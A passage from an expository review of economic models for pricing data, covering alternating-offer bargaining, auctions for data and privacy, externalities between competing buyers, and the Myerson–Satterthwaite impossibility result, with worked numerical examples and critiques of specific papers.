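That benefit grows to 10 when the other company offers 60, then falls to zero when it offers 100, because the seller would no longer need this buyer. Ray and colleagues likewise find that a moderately high outside option can make a demonstration profitable, even if the buyer was not underestimating the data's value.

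A demonstration is easier to justify when the buyer underestimates the data. If the retailer believes the delivery company's file is worth 20, it will not pay the 30 that the seller needs. Once a demonstration convinces the retailer that the file is worth 70, they can agree on a price of 50. Ray and colleagues add that when demonstrations are costly, the seller can give one that reveals only part of the information.

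The outcome is different when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. Daley and Green's *Bargaining and news* models a buyer who gradually learns about such a seller while making frequent offers. The buyer gains nothing from being able to negotiate a better price. It even makes some offers that would lose it money if accepted, because a refusal speeds up its learning.

### Alternating offers

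Nash's theory doesn't explain why anyone would concede. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced a model in which the two sides concede because an agreement is worth less to them the later it comes. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the side that refused makes the next proposal, and this can continue forever. Each side has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit received a round later. The seller's discount factor is δ_s and the buyer's is δ_b.

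Let x be the seller's share of the total gain when the seller makes the offer, and y its share when the buyer does. The buyer offers just enough for the seller to accept now instead of waiting a round to propose x:

y = δ_s × x.

The seller likewise leaves the buyer just as much as the buyer could get by refusing and making its own offer:

1 − x = δ_b × (1 − y).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

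x = (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s × δ_b).

With δ_s = 0.9 and δ_b = 0.8, the seller's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, so the seller asks for 30 + 0.714 × 40, or about 58.6. The retailer could refuse and offer 55.7 in the next round, for a gain of 14.3. At its discount factor, that gain is worth only 11.4 today, the same as it gains by accepting 58.6. The retailer therefore accepts at once, and the possibility of a counter-offer affects the price even though no one makes one.

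The table shows how the price depends on patience and on who makes the first offer.

| Discount factors | Seller makes first offer | Buyer makes first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 0.9, buyer 0.8 | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Both 0.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Seller 0.8, buyer 0.9 | 44.3 | 41.4 |

The price here depends more on patience than on who makes the first offer. If the sides can reply faster, they lose less from each round of delay, and the advantage of going first disappears. With the patience levels in the first row, the price approaches 57.2 whoever starts. Rubinstein's model then gives the same price as the generalized version of Nash's, with β determined by relative patience. If the two sides are equally patient, the price approaches 50, as in Nash's model.

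The form of impatience can matter even more. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each side a fixed amount. If a round costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2, a seller who makes the first offer takes the entire gain, and the price is 70. With the costs reversed, the seller gets only 1, and the price is 31. Data sales probably involve both kinds of impatience. A forecast loses value as it ages, which acts like a discount factor, and lawyers' hourly fees act like a fixed cost per round.

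### Why both sides need to know the limits

The seller needs to know the buyer's limit of 70 to calculate its opening price of 58.6. The buyer needs to know the seller's limit and patience to decide whether to refuse, because these determine which counter-offer the seller would accept. Calculating Nash's product also requires both limits.

Suppose the seller believes the retailer's limit is 80. It asks for 65.7, and a retailer with a limit of 70 refuses. The seller must decide whether it was wrong about the limit or the retailer's limit is 80 and it is pretending otherwise. A retailer with a limit of 80 would save about 7 by convincing the seller that its limit was 70. Rubinstein's formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that neither side has anything to learn from the other's offers.

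The formula also predicts that every worthwhile deal happens immediately. But in Freyberger and Larsen's (2023) study of alternating offers on eBay, 35% of negotiations for the median product failed even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. Such failures can occur when buyers and sellers don't know each other's price limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade in that situation without a subsidy.

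A platform could ask both sides for their limits and apply the formula, but this gives them a reason to lie. The price is 58.6 if both report truthfully, but it rises to 61.4 if only the seller lies, reporting 40 instead of 30, and falls to 51.4 if only the buyer lies, reporting 60 instead of 70. Two of the data-pricing models below still rely on a platform or manager to collect these limits.

### Four sellers, four buyers and a platform

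Mi and colleagues try to extend Rubinstein's model to many traders with hidden price limits. Each seller gives a platform a reservation price based on the cost of producing its data plus a minimum profit. Buyers report their budgets and form an alliance that bargains with each seller.

The platform multiplies the seller's reservation price by a quality score between 0.2 and 1.2, in which accuracy has a weight of 55%, and uses the result as the seller's limit in the negotiation. A seller that needs 300 and whose data scores 0.6 enters with a limit of 180. This conflicts with the usual meaning of a reservation price, because low quality reduces what buyers will pay but not what the seller needs.

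The buyers' limit for a dataset depends on how useful it is to them. Mi and colleagues measure this with the Shapley value, the average improvement in a buyer's machine-learning model when the dataset is added to each possible combination of the others. Each buyer divides its budget among the sellers in proportion to their datasets' Shapley values, and the alliance's limit for a dataset is the sum of what its member buyers allocate to it.

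Patience comes from a satisfaction index, I, which combines usefulness (42%) with quality (58%). A buyer that likes the data more is in a greater hurry to get it:

δ_b = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−k × I)),

where k is 7, 10, 15 or 20. The platform can raise this discount factor, up to almost double, by disclosing more information. That more disclosure leads to lower prices in their results is therefore a consequence of this assumption.

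Mi and colleagues assume that buyers cannot see a seller's reservation price, but that they know from earlier research the smallest margin α the seller will accept above that price and the probability p1 that the seller will ask for a high price.

The simulation used ten topics from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 posts from online discussion groups. Sellers' reservation prices ranged from 200 to 400 and buyers' budgets from 600 to 1,000. In one scenario, the first seller owned 30% of the data, including every post on one topic, such as space. This seller received 1,497 against a reservation price of 366. A second seller with the same number of posts but no exclusive topic received 392 against a reservation price of 345.

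Mi and colleagues present this as evidence that their model captures the value of a monopoly, but much of the gap follows from the rule for dividing budgets. One of the four buyers wanted only the exclusive topic, so its whole budget went toward the first seller's data. When all four wanted every topic, the price fell to 950. In another scenario, where the first seller owned only the exclusive topic and all buyers wanted every topic, that seller received only 368, against a reservation price of 343.

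Random draws also affected the prices. When all four sellers had equal shares of every topic, their profits still ranged from 218 to 521 in one set of results. Mi and colleagues describe these differences as insignificant.

### Checking the price formula

The following checks are this reference's own analysis. They begin with the alliance's counter-offer, which Mi and colleagues set at

P2 = r_s + δ_s × (P3 − r_s),

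where r_s is the seller's limit and P3 is what the seller would ask for next. This is Rubinstein's reasoning, and it requires the buyers to know r_s, the number the model says is hidden from them. Knowing only the margin α is not enough.

A more serious problem is what the alliance believes it will pay. When the seller asks for P1, the model gives the alliance a payoff from accepting of

p1 × (r_b − P1) + (1 − p1) × (r_b − (1 + α) × r_s),

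where r_b is the alliance's limit. In other words, the alliance expects to pay P1 with probability p1 and a lower price otherwise. But it has already seen the offer, and if it accepts, it pays P1.

Take r_s = 300, r_b = 900, α = 0.5 and p1 = 0.9, and let the buyers be so impatient that a later deal is worth nothing to them. They accept any offer with a payoff of at least zero. At a price of 950 they lose 50, but the formula also gives them a 10% chance of paying only 450. The two parts cancel out:

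0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 450 = 0.

The model therefore predicts a price of 950, which is 50 more than the buyers' budget.

Buyers are normally this impatient in the model. Before the platform's adjustment, the formula for δ_b never gives more than 0.5. For a dataset with average quality scores and a quarter of the total usefulness, the satisfaction index is about 0.5 and δ_b is below 0.03, so a gain of 100 in the next round is worth less than 3 today. The published prices suggest that the simulated buyers were more patient. When all four wanted every topic in the first scenario, they paid 3,009 of their combined budgets of 3,394. Buyers with such a low δ_b would have paid roughly the full amount.

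The derivation also contains an algebraic slip. An earlier step multiplies δ_s × δ_b by p2, the alliance's belief in the second round that the price will be high, but the final formula mistakenly drops p2 from this product. The table shows the effect for the same example, with δ_s = 0.8 and p2 = 0.45.

| | Buyers with δ_b near 0 | Buyers with δ_b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues' formula | 950 | 952 |
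| Their formula with p2 restored | 950 | 800 |
| Rubinstein's formula | 900 | 829 |

The simulation may have used the correct version, because Mi and colleagues report that the seller's profit rises with p2, which happens in this example only when the missing factor is restored. The formula's last term should also multiply the seller's limit, as the preceding step requires. With the buyers' limit instead, the price of 950 would become 250, less than the seller will accept.

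Even with the algebra corrected, this would not be a model of hidden limits. In a game with incomplete information, the buyers would learn from the seller's offers. A high opening price would lead them to think some reservation prices more likely and others less likely, and the seller would take this into account when choosing its offer. In this model, p1 is fixed at 0.9 and p2 is a random number between 0 and p1, whatever the seller asks for.

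If both probabilities are 1, buyers expect to pay the price they agreed to, and the corrected formula becomes Rubinstein's. The model then again assumes that both sides know the limits.

### Bargaining over price and privacy

Jung and Park (2019), in *Privacy Bargaining with Fairness*, model bargaining over privacy as well as price. People sell personal data after adding noise to it under differential privacy. A parameter called ε controls the noise, and a higher ε means less noise and less privacy. The two sides negotiate a price per unit of ε and how much ε to trade.

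Each person tells a market manager the highest ε they will allow and the unit price they require. Each buyer reports the lowest ε it can use, its own unit price and its budget. The manager matches buyers with sellers and calculates

unit price = ω × (seller's price) + (1 − ω) × (buyer's price),

where ω is Rubinstein's share for the seller.

Jung and Park's formula reverses the effect of patience if the reported prices are the lowest the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. Suppose those prices are 3 and 7, and ω is 0.714. In Rubinstein's model, the seller gets 71% of the gain, so the price is about 5.9. In Jung and Park's formula, 71% of the weight goes to the seller's own minimum, so the price is about 4.1, and it would be even lower if the seller were more patient.

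Jung and Park count any price below the seller's number as a loss to the seller and any price above the buyer's as a loss to the buyer. If the seller requires 7 and the buyer will pay only 3, the formula sets the price at 5.9 and both lose, but the manager still makes them trade at the buyer's minimum ε. The formula would make sense if the two numbers were opening demands, with the seller asking for more than the buyer offers.

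The manager also infers patience from the prices, treating sellers with higher asking prices as more patient and buyers with higher offers as less patient. In Rubinstein's model, patience and limits are separate. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy might also need money urgently.

Jung and Park recognize that participants could misreport their prices. To discourage this, the manager records everyone's gains and losses and adjusts their bargaining weights in later trades, so that honest participants' losses should even out over time. In a simulation with 400 sellers and 10 buyers, this had little effect. After 100 transactions, the median seller's profit was 222, compared with 161 under bargaining alone, and the median buyer's was about 82,000, compared with about 76,000. Buyers earned more than sellers partly because each buyer traded with 10 to 20 sellers at a time.

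Adding a stage after the basic trade helped more. In this stage, buyers could purchase additional ε at a price that took fairness between sellers into account. This raised the median seller's profit to 2,028 and reduced the worst seller's loss from about 6,500 to 809. The new method mainly protects the sellers who would otherwise do worst, since an older pricing method gave the median seller slightly more, 2,378, but left the worst one with a loss of 6,206.

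*PRIVATA* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2019) builds a data market around this kind of negotiation. The manager sets the price and sees both sides' requirements, so each trader's limits are hidden from the other trader but not from the manager. Jung and Park list bargaining without this disclosure as future work.

### Software agents that trade training data

In *UxV-DPN*, Baghcheband, Soares and Reis (2025) propose a simpler procedure for software agents that buy training data from each other. The seller names a price. The buyer accepts if that price is no higher than its own and ends the negotiation if it is more than 25% higher. Otherwise, the buyer counters with its own price, which the seller accepts if it is less than 25% below the original request. The procedure could continue for many rounds, but the experiments stopped after one.

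Both prices are multiples of the same number, the seller's estimate of how much the data improves a model. The seller multiplies this estimate by a factor that rises as the seller spends its budget, and the buyer multiplies it by a factor that depends on its willingness to pay, the accuracy of its current model and how much of its budget remains. The estimate cancels out when the agents compare the two prices. By this reference's own analysis, the quality of the data therefore does not affect whether they agree, and a seller that inflates its estimate by 10% raises both prices by 10% without making a refusal more likely.

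The fixed tolerance also gives buyers a reason to understate their price. If the seller asks for 60 and the buyer's own price is 70, the buyer should accept at once. If it instead acts as though its price were 50, it counters with 50 and the seller accepts. The prescribed strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Baghcheband and colleagues assume that neither side is malicious and leave the procedure's theoretical properties to later work.

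In a test on 48 public datasets, five agents each started with a budget of 1,000 and used the data they bought to improve a simple classification model. Trading through bargaining raised accuracy by about 5% compared with no trade. Under a simpler rule, where buyers paid the asking price whenever they could afford it, accuracy rose by about 6% but payments nearly doubled.

Baghcheband and colleagues conclude that their procedure is more cost-effective, which is true for an agent as a buyer. But the agents also sell to each other, so any money a buyer saves is income lost to another agent. Across all five agents, the payments cancel out, and the simpler rule produced the more accurate models.

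## Auction models: bids used to reveal what buyers and sellers will accept

When a platform applies a bargaining formula, buyers can gain by understating the most they would pay, and sellers can gain by overstating the least they would accept. Auction theorists look for payment rules that remove this incentive to misreport. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. Each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

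Suppose the retailer with a limit of 70 has one rival. If the rival bids 50, the retailer pays 50 whether it bids 60 or 70, so bidding low saves nothing. If the rival bids 65, the retailer loses by bidding 60, though it could have bought the file for 65. If the rival bids 80, the retailer can win only by paying 80 for a file worth 70 to it. The retailer's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding exactly 70 is never worse than any other bid. Economists call an auction rule with this property truthful. The retailer doesn't need to know or guess the rival's limit, whereas the bargainers in Rubinstein's model need to know each other's.

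### Unlimited copies

Suppose a file is worth 100, 60 and 20 to three buyers who don't compete with each other, and selling it costs the seller nothing. In a second-price auction, one copy sells for 60. The usual extension to several copies charges every winner the highest losing bid, so two copies sell for 20 each. With three copies there is no losing bid, so the price is zero. Buyers bid up the price only when they risk not getting a copy, and that risk disappears when the seller can copy the file for everyone at no cost.

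A minimum price restores some of the revenue. With a minimum of 60, the seller sells two copies for a total of 120. A minimum of 100 would bring in 100 from one buyer, and a minimum of 20 would bring in 60 from three.

However, if the seller collects the bids and then charges whichever price earns the most, a buyer can gain by bidding below their limit. The buyer with a limit of 60 could bid 51 instead. Two sales at 51 earn 102, more than a single sale at 100, so the price would fall to 51. To remove this incentive, the seller must set each buyer's minimum price without using that buyer's own bid, relying instead on prior beliefs or other buyers' bids.

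Roger Myerson's 1981 theory uses the seller's prior beliefs. For a seller with a limit of 30 and buyers' limits spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best auction reserve price was 65. If the seller's cost is zero and there is one buyer, expected revenue at a reserve of r is

r × (100 − r)/100.

The derivative, (100 − 2r)/100, is zero at r = 50, where expected revenue is 25.

For more general cases, Myerson replaced a buyer's value v with a virtual value,

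v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F and f describe the distribution of limits, as before. The subtracted term allows for the discount that buyers with higher values would also get if the seller served a buyer at v. In this example, the virtual value is 2v − 100. It is positive above 50, so the seller should serve only buyers whose value is above 50.

When copies are unlimited, selling to one buyer takes nothing from another, so Myerson's auction becomes a single posted price for everyone. With three buyers whose limits range from 0 to 100, that price is 50 and earns 75 on average. The seller could create scarcity by auctioning a single copy with a reserve of 50, but that would earn only about 53.

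To set the reserve, the auctioneer must know the seller's cost and the distribution of buyers' limits, but not each buyer's limit. Using the wrong distribution can reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose the seller charges 50 because it believes limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they are actually spread evenly from 0 to 200, the seller earns an average of 37.5 per buyer, when the best price, 100, would earn 50. If the seller makes the opposite mistake and charges 100 when all limits are below 100, it sells nothing.

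### Bidding for accuracy

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market that sets its price using earlier bids and therefore needs no common prior. They also wanted to help buyers who cannot tell which datasets will be useful. In their example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand, and retail stores sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors. The company doesn't know which counts will improve its forecast, but it knows what forecasting errors cost, so it can bid, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy.

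The market handles one buyer at a time:

1. The marketplace sets a price before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer submits its prediction task, here its past demand figures, and a bid for accuracy.
3. If the bid is below the price, the marketplace degrades the data, for example by adding noise in proportion to the shortfall.
4. The marketplace trains a model on the data and gives the buyer the predictions but not the data.
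5. The buyer pays according to the gain in accuracy.
6. The marketplace divides the payment among the sellers and updates its price.

The buyer pays only for a measured improvement, so it doesn't have to judge the data beforehand. The buyer also never receives the data and so can't copy or resell it.

Let G(b) be the accuracy gained with a bid of b. The payment, which follows a rule by Myerson, is

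b × G(b) − (the area under G from 0 to b).

Suppose the full data adds 10 points of accuracy, the price is 40, and a bid below 40 gets a proportional share of those points, so a bid of 30 gets 7.5. A company that values a point at 60 and bids 60 receives accuracy worth 600. The area under G up to 60 is 400, so the company pays 600 − 400 = 200 and gains 400. If it bid 30, it would pay 112.5, but its gain would fall to 337.5. Overbidding doesn't help either. A company that values a point at 30 gains 112.5 by bidding 30 and 100 by bidding 40.

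Degrading the data can reduce the market's revenue. In Myerson's theory, a single take-it-or-leave-it price earns the most when buyers differ only in how much they value a good. Agarwal and colleagues respond that their buyers also have different prediction tasks. If one dataset helps only some buyers and another helps only the rest, the market should price the two separately. But their market uses one price for all the data because learning a separate price for each dataset would take too much computation.

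When all buyers have the same task, degrading the data reduces revenue. If the value of a point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a take-it-or-leave-it price of 50 per point earns 250 on average. The proportional rule in the example earns at most 187.5, at a price of 75. Agarwal and colleagues leave open how best to degrade data.

The market updates its price using multiplicative weights. It starts with a list of candidate prices, all with equal weight. After each bid, it calculates what each candidate would have earned and gives larger weight increases to those that would have earned more. It then draws the next price at random in proportion to the weights. In the example, a bid of 90 would have earned 200 at a price of 40 and 400 at a price of 80, so the higher price becomes more likely. A bid of 30 would have earned about 113 at a price of 40 and 56 at a price of 80, which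 makes the lower price more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that as the number of buyers, N, grows, average revenue per buyer approaches what the best fixed price would have earned, whatever the sequence of buyers. Their bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N). A hundred buyers may be too few for the guarantee to be useful, but the bound is about seven times tighter with ten thousand.

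### What the sellers receive

The marketplace divides each payment among sellers using the Shapley value, which Mi and colleagues also used to measure a dataset's usefulness. Paying each seller for the accuracy lost when their dataset is removed would be simpler, but two sellers with identical data would both get nothing, since either dataset could replace the other.

Under the Shapley value, a seller can increase its share at no cost by copying its data. Two sellers with identical data each get half. If seller A uploads a second copy under another name, A gets two thirds and seller B one third, although the predictions are no better. Agarwal and colleagues therefore multiply each share by a penalty factor that shrinks exponentially as the data's similarity to everything else on sale increases. At the penalty strength in their example, copying cuts A's total share from about 18% to 9%.

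This rule deters copying but doesn't pay out all the revenue. Even before A makes a copy, the two sellers together get only about 37% of what the buyer paid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both pay out all the revenue and resist copying if sellers are anonymous. A's copy also cuts B's share from 18% to under 5%, even though B copied nothing. A seller that cared more about hurting a competitor than about its own income could exploit this by making copies.

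Sellers in this market cannot state a reservation price, so bids can reveal only what buyers will pay. Sellers supply data, the marketplace sets the price, and they receive whatever share the formula gives them. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers already have the data, have no privacy concerns and want as much revenue as possible, which amounts to a reservation price of zero. The delivery company with a limit of 30 could stay out, but it couldn't tell the market that it would accept 30 and not 20.

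### Auctions in which people sell their privacy

In a procurement auction, the sellers make the bids. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) models the purchase of personal data this way. The buyer is an analyst who wants to know how many people in a group have an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already has this information, so people cannot lie about their condition, but they can lie about how much they mind the use of their data.

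The analyst receives a noisy count, and ε measures the privacy that person i loses, as in differential privacy. In the simplest version, the loss costs that person v_i × ε, which is their reservation price. Only person i knows v_i.

To get an accurate count, an analyst must buy a little privacy from most people. Ghosh and Roth prove that to estimate the number of cases among 1,000 people to within 50, the analyst must buy an ε of at least 0.005 from at least 800 of them. Random sampling doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might be sampled bears some risk. The analyst must therefore buy the same amount of privacy from enough people as cheaply as possible.

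If the analyst has a fixed accuracy target, the auction buys from the k people with the lowest costs and pays each the next-lowest cost after theirs as a group. This is a second-price auction in reverse. Someone who overstates their cost either gets the same payment or loses the sale.

Ghosh and Roth's other auction, FairQuery, starts from a fixed budget B. With n people, it finds the largest k for which the kth-cheapest person would accept B/k for an ε of 1/(n − k). Suppose the 1,000 people have values of v from $1 to $1,000, one dollar apart. With a budget of $3,200, FairQuery buys an ε of 0.005 from each of 800 people for $4. It counts the cases among those 800, adds 100 as a guess for the other 200, and then adds noise.

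The result is within 320 of the truth at least two times out of three, which is very imprecise for a group of 1,000. With $18,050, the auction could pay 950 people $19 each and reduce that error to 80. Each person now needs more money because less noise means a larger privacy loss, so the amount one person needs depends on how many others sell.

Ghosh and Roth show that no truthful auction can achieve better accuracy on this budget if it pays every seller the same price and buys the same amount of privacy from each.

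### When the asking price is itself sensitive

People who have the condition may ask for more money than people who don't, which would make the sellers who ask for the least unrepresentative. The accuracy guarantee still holds, because the auction buys from most people and its error bound allows for the worst case among the rest.

The auction does not compensate people for what their asking prices reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits an oncologist and then raises her price. Anyone who notices the change learns something about her health, even if the analyst never uses her medical record.

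They prove that when people's costs can be arbitrarily high, no auction that asks for those costs can protect them, compensate everyone and still produce a useful estimate. The argument goes as follows:

- Any useful estimate requires a total privacy loss of at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, across all participants.
- The analyst must therefore pay at least 0.29 times the lowest cost in the group. If everyone's cost is $1 million, that is about $288,000.
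- The analyst sees the total payment, so differential privacy must cover that too. It requires that any total that is impossible for one set of costs is impossible for every set.
- A total below $288,000 is then impossible even when everyone's cost is $1. Since the same reasoning works for any amount, no finite payment is possible.

The obvious remedy is to cap the costs people may report, but anyone whose cost is above the cap then stays out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the condition, and half of those value their privacy above the cap. The analyst would find 50 cases among 950 participants, about 5% instead of 10%, and couldn't tell how large the error was. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (2011) mentions newer models that try to handle this correlation between privacy costs and data, and *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*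 (2012) studies it too.

### Paying to keep data from a competitor

The auctions so far assume that a buyer doesn't care who else gets the data. Suppose instead that two competing firms would each gain 100 from exclusive access to a file but only 40 if they both had it. If a firm without the file loses nothing when the other gets it, the seller should sell to only one, because two bids of 100 give a price of 100, while selling to both brings in at most 80. But a firm will bid 100 only if it believes that the seller won't sell another copy later. *Data sales and data dilution*, by Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, argues that data sellers cannot credibly promise this.

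The answer changes if the firm without the file loses customers to the firm that has it. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities*, give firm i a payoff, before payment, of

v_i × x_i − (the sum of η_ij × x_j over all competitors j).

Here x_i is 1 if firm i gets the data and 0 if it doesn't, v_i is what the data is worth to firm i, and η_ij is the harm to firm i when firm j gets the data. With v = 100 and η = 60, a firm gains 100 from exclusive access and 40 from shared access, as before, but loses 60 if only its competitor gets the data.

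Suppose the seller knows these numbers and can commit to supplying the competitor of any firm that refuses to pay. The table shows the most it could collect.

| Who gets the file | Total value to the firms | Most the seller can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 200 |
| One | 40 | 160 |
| Neither | 0 | 120 |

Sharing now earns the seller the most and also creates the most value. Each firm pays 100 for access worth only 40 to it, because it would lose 60 if it refused. In every row, the seller collects 120 more than the file is worth to the two firms together, and each firm ends up 60 worse off than if the file didn't exist.

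The threat behind these payments isn't always believable. It is believable when the seller supplies both firms, because each knows the seller would supply its competitor anyway. But to be paid for supplying neither, the seller must convince each firm that refusing to pay would lead the seller to give the file to its competitor, even for free.

Agarwal and colleagues then make the values private, so the seller knows only how they are distributed. Take two firms whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Each firm knows how much harm it would do to the other, and that harm averages 20 whatever the firm's value. The seller ignores what firms report about the harm and subtracts the average from the virtual value. A firm gets the data if

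2v − 100 − 20 ≥ 0,

so the threshold rises from 50 to 60. A firm that gets the data pays 60, and every firm pays a further 20 whenever its competitor doesn't get it. Average revenue per firm is then 36, compared with 25 when there is no harm, although the chance that a firm gets the data falls from 50% to 40%. Even a firm that values the data at 10, and will never receive it, pays 12 on average. An auction meant to create the most value for the firms would use a threshold of 20.

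The problem is much harder if only each firm knows the harm it would suffer. Agarwal and colleagues prove that finding the auction with the highest revenue is then as hard as finding the best way to sell several items to one buyer, which is difficult even for two items and may involve bundles and lotteries. They solve only restricted cases, such as when the harm is a known multiple of a firm's own value. In *Strategy-Proof Data Auctions with Negative Externalities*, even the identity of a buyer's competitors is private.

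### Why exclusive information is hard to sell

Unlike a firm that loses an auction for a machine, a firm that loses an auction for information can still guess. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) models this with merchants who must decide which of two products to offer a customer. A platform knows which one the customer prefers and sells recommendations. A merchant gains when it offers the right product and loses when a competitor offers the right product. Only the merchant knows its own profit margin.

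With the previous numbers, offering the right product in this game is worth 100, and a competitor's right choice costs 60. If both products are equally likely to be right, an uninformed competitor is still right half the time. Exclusive information is therefore worth 70 on average, and would be worth 100 only if the competitor were always wrong.

The platform can mislead the competitor only if its recommendations are right often enough for merchants to follow them, because a merchant that knew they were usually wrong would do the opposite. Bonatti and colleagues find that the platform does best by giving every merchant the right recommendation when all their margins are low. This leaves it room to mislead some merchants when a competitor has a much higher margin. The limits on exclusivity tighten as competition gets fiercer.

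As in the previous model, merchants may pay without learning anything useful, because the platform sometimes misleads their competitors too. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the platform can commit to a rule for giving wrong advice and that everyone knows that rule and the distribution of margins.

### Posted prices with harm between buyers

In *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, Hossain and Chen (2023) doubt that auctions suit data. A buyer facing ten datasets would have to value 1,024 possible combinations, and buyers often learn what data is worth only by using it. Hossain and Chen instead study fixed prices, the usual arrangement on platforms such as AWS Data Exchange.

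If the harm a buyer suffers depends only on what others purchase, the buyer does best to ignore that harm and buy whatever gives it the largest gain. With the numbers above and a price of 90, both firms buy the file. Each gains 10 from its own purchase and loses 60 from the other's, so each ends up 50 worse off than if neither had bought.

Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge each buyer for the harm it is predicted to cause and compensate it for the harm it is predicted to suffer. The charges and compensation sum to zero across buyers. If the platform predicts the harm accurately and charges for all of it, the buyers reach the outcome that is best for them as a group.

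That outcome isn't always best when the seller's payoff is included. Hossain and Chen define welfare as the sum of the buyers' payoffs, so a payment to a seller counts only as a loss. In the example, a charge of 60 makes both firms stop buying, which raises their combined payoff from −100 to 0 but costs the seller 180 in revenue. The charge therefore eliminates the combined gain of 80 that the three parties had made from the trade.

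The proposal also requires the platform to estimate how much each purchase harms each competitor. If the platform relied on firms' own reports, they would have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

### Buyers who return

*A Marketplace for Data* assumes that each buyer enters the market only once, so a buyer has no reason to care how its bid affects later prices. This assumption doesn't fit a logistics company that needs a new forecast every week, because its bid this week could affect the prices it faces later.

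The company in the earlier example values a point of accuracy at 90. An honest bid earns it 500 when the price is 80 and 700 when the price is 40. If it bids 30 at a price of 80, it receives poorer predictions and earns about 281, which is 219 less than an honest bid would earn. But the low bid also makes a price of 40 more likely in future, and each later purchase at 40 instead of 80 saves the company 200. If its bid were enough to lower the price, the company would recover its loss after two more purchases. In a market with thousands of buyers, one bid hardly changes the weights, so underbidding is mainly a problem when a few large buyers make most of the bids.

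Castro Fernandez's *Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* (2022) develops a pricing algorithm for such cases and evaluates it with simulations and a user study. Some buyers bid low to move the price, and Zhang and colleagues also describe buyers who keep bidding low in the hope that one bid will succeed. One of the algorithm's defenses, Epoch-Shield, updates the price only after a batch of bids, which limits the influence of any single bid. Another makes buyers wait before bidding again, so they lose time when a low bid fails.

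A waiting period works best on buyers who need the data soon. It would deter a company whose forecast is due tomorrow from bidding low, but a researcher with no deadline could bid low, wait and try again. The marketplace must also recognize returning buyers, since a buyer with a second account could avoid the wait.

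## When both sides hide their reservation prices

A second-price auction gives buyers a reason to bid honestly, and Ghosh and Roth's reverse auction does the same for sellers. In both cases, only one side hides its reservation price. When a single seller and a single buyer both hide theirs, no payment rule can give both a reason to bid honestly and also ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, unless an outsider contributes money.

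### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for two traders and a single object. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Each trader knows their own limit, and the two limits are independent of each other.
- Every value within a trader's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both traders know how likely each value is, which is the common prior.
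- Each trader wants the highest expected profit and will stay out if, knowing their own limit, they expect a loss.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, because a mediator could copy any of them. The mediator would ask both traders for their limits, work out what they would have done in the original procedure, and impose the outcome. A trader with a reason to lie to the mediator would also have had a reason to act differently in the original procedure. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to study mediators to whom both traders tell the truth.

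Suppose the buyer's and seller's limits are each spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the mediator wants every worthwhile trade to happen. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported limit and pay the seller the buyer's reported limit. Neither trader's report affects their own price, so both report honestly. But if the retailer's limit is 70 and the delivery company's is 30, the retailer pays 30, the delivery company receives 70, and the mediator has to cover the difference of 40.

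No other rule can do this more cheaply. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with a limit of 70 gets the file with probability 0.7. A buyer with a limit of 71 who claimed a limit of 70 would gain as much as that buyer, plus 1 more whenever a trade occurs, or 0.7 more on average. To keep this buyer honest, the mediator must let it gain at least as much by telling the truth.

Adding up these steps from 0 to 70 gives an expected gain of 24.5. For a buyer with a limit of 70, this is the whole gain from trade, meaning the buyer's limit minus the seller's, averaged over all the sellers it could meet. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect the whole gain from its trades. Trade produces that gain only once, so an outsider has to pay the same amount again. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula puts the minimum subsidy in this example at 16.7 per pair of traders, which equals the expected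 gain from efficient trade between them.

### How much trade sealed offers lose

Without a subsidy, each side shades its offer to get a better price. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) studies sealed offers, the game in which both sides secretly write down a price and trade at the midpoint, but with private limits. If those limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c write

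buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 8.33,

seller's offer = 2c/3 + 25.

A buyer with a limit of 70 therefore offers 55. If it offered 56, it would also trade with sellers asking between 55 and 56, and gain about 15 from each. But it would pay half a unit more to every seller asking between 25 and 55, and there are 30 times as many of those sellers. The extra cost is 30 × 0.5 = 15, which cancels the gain, so the buyer has no reason to change its offer.

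Under these formulas, the two sides trade only if v − c is at least 25. A seller with a limit of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a limit of 70 offers 55, so they trade at 50. A seller with a limit of 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a limit of 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade, although a deal would have been worth 20.

The table compares this equilibrium with other ways of trading when limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

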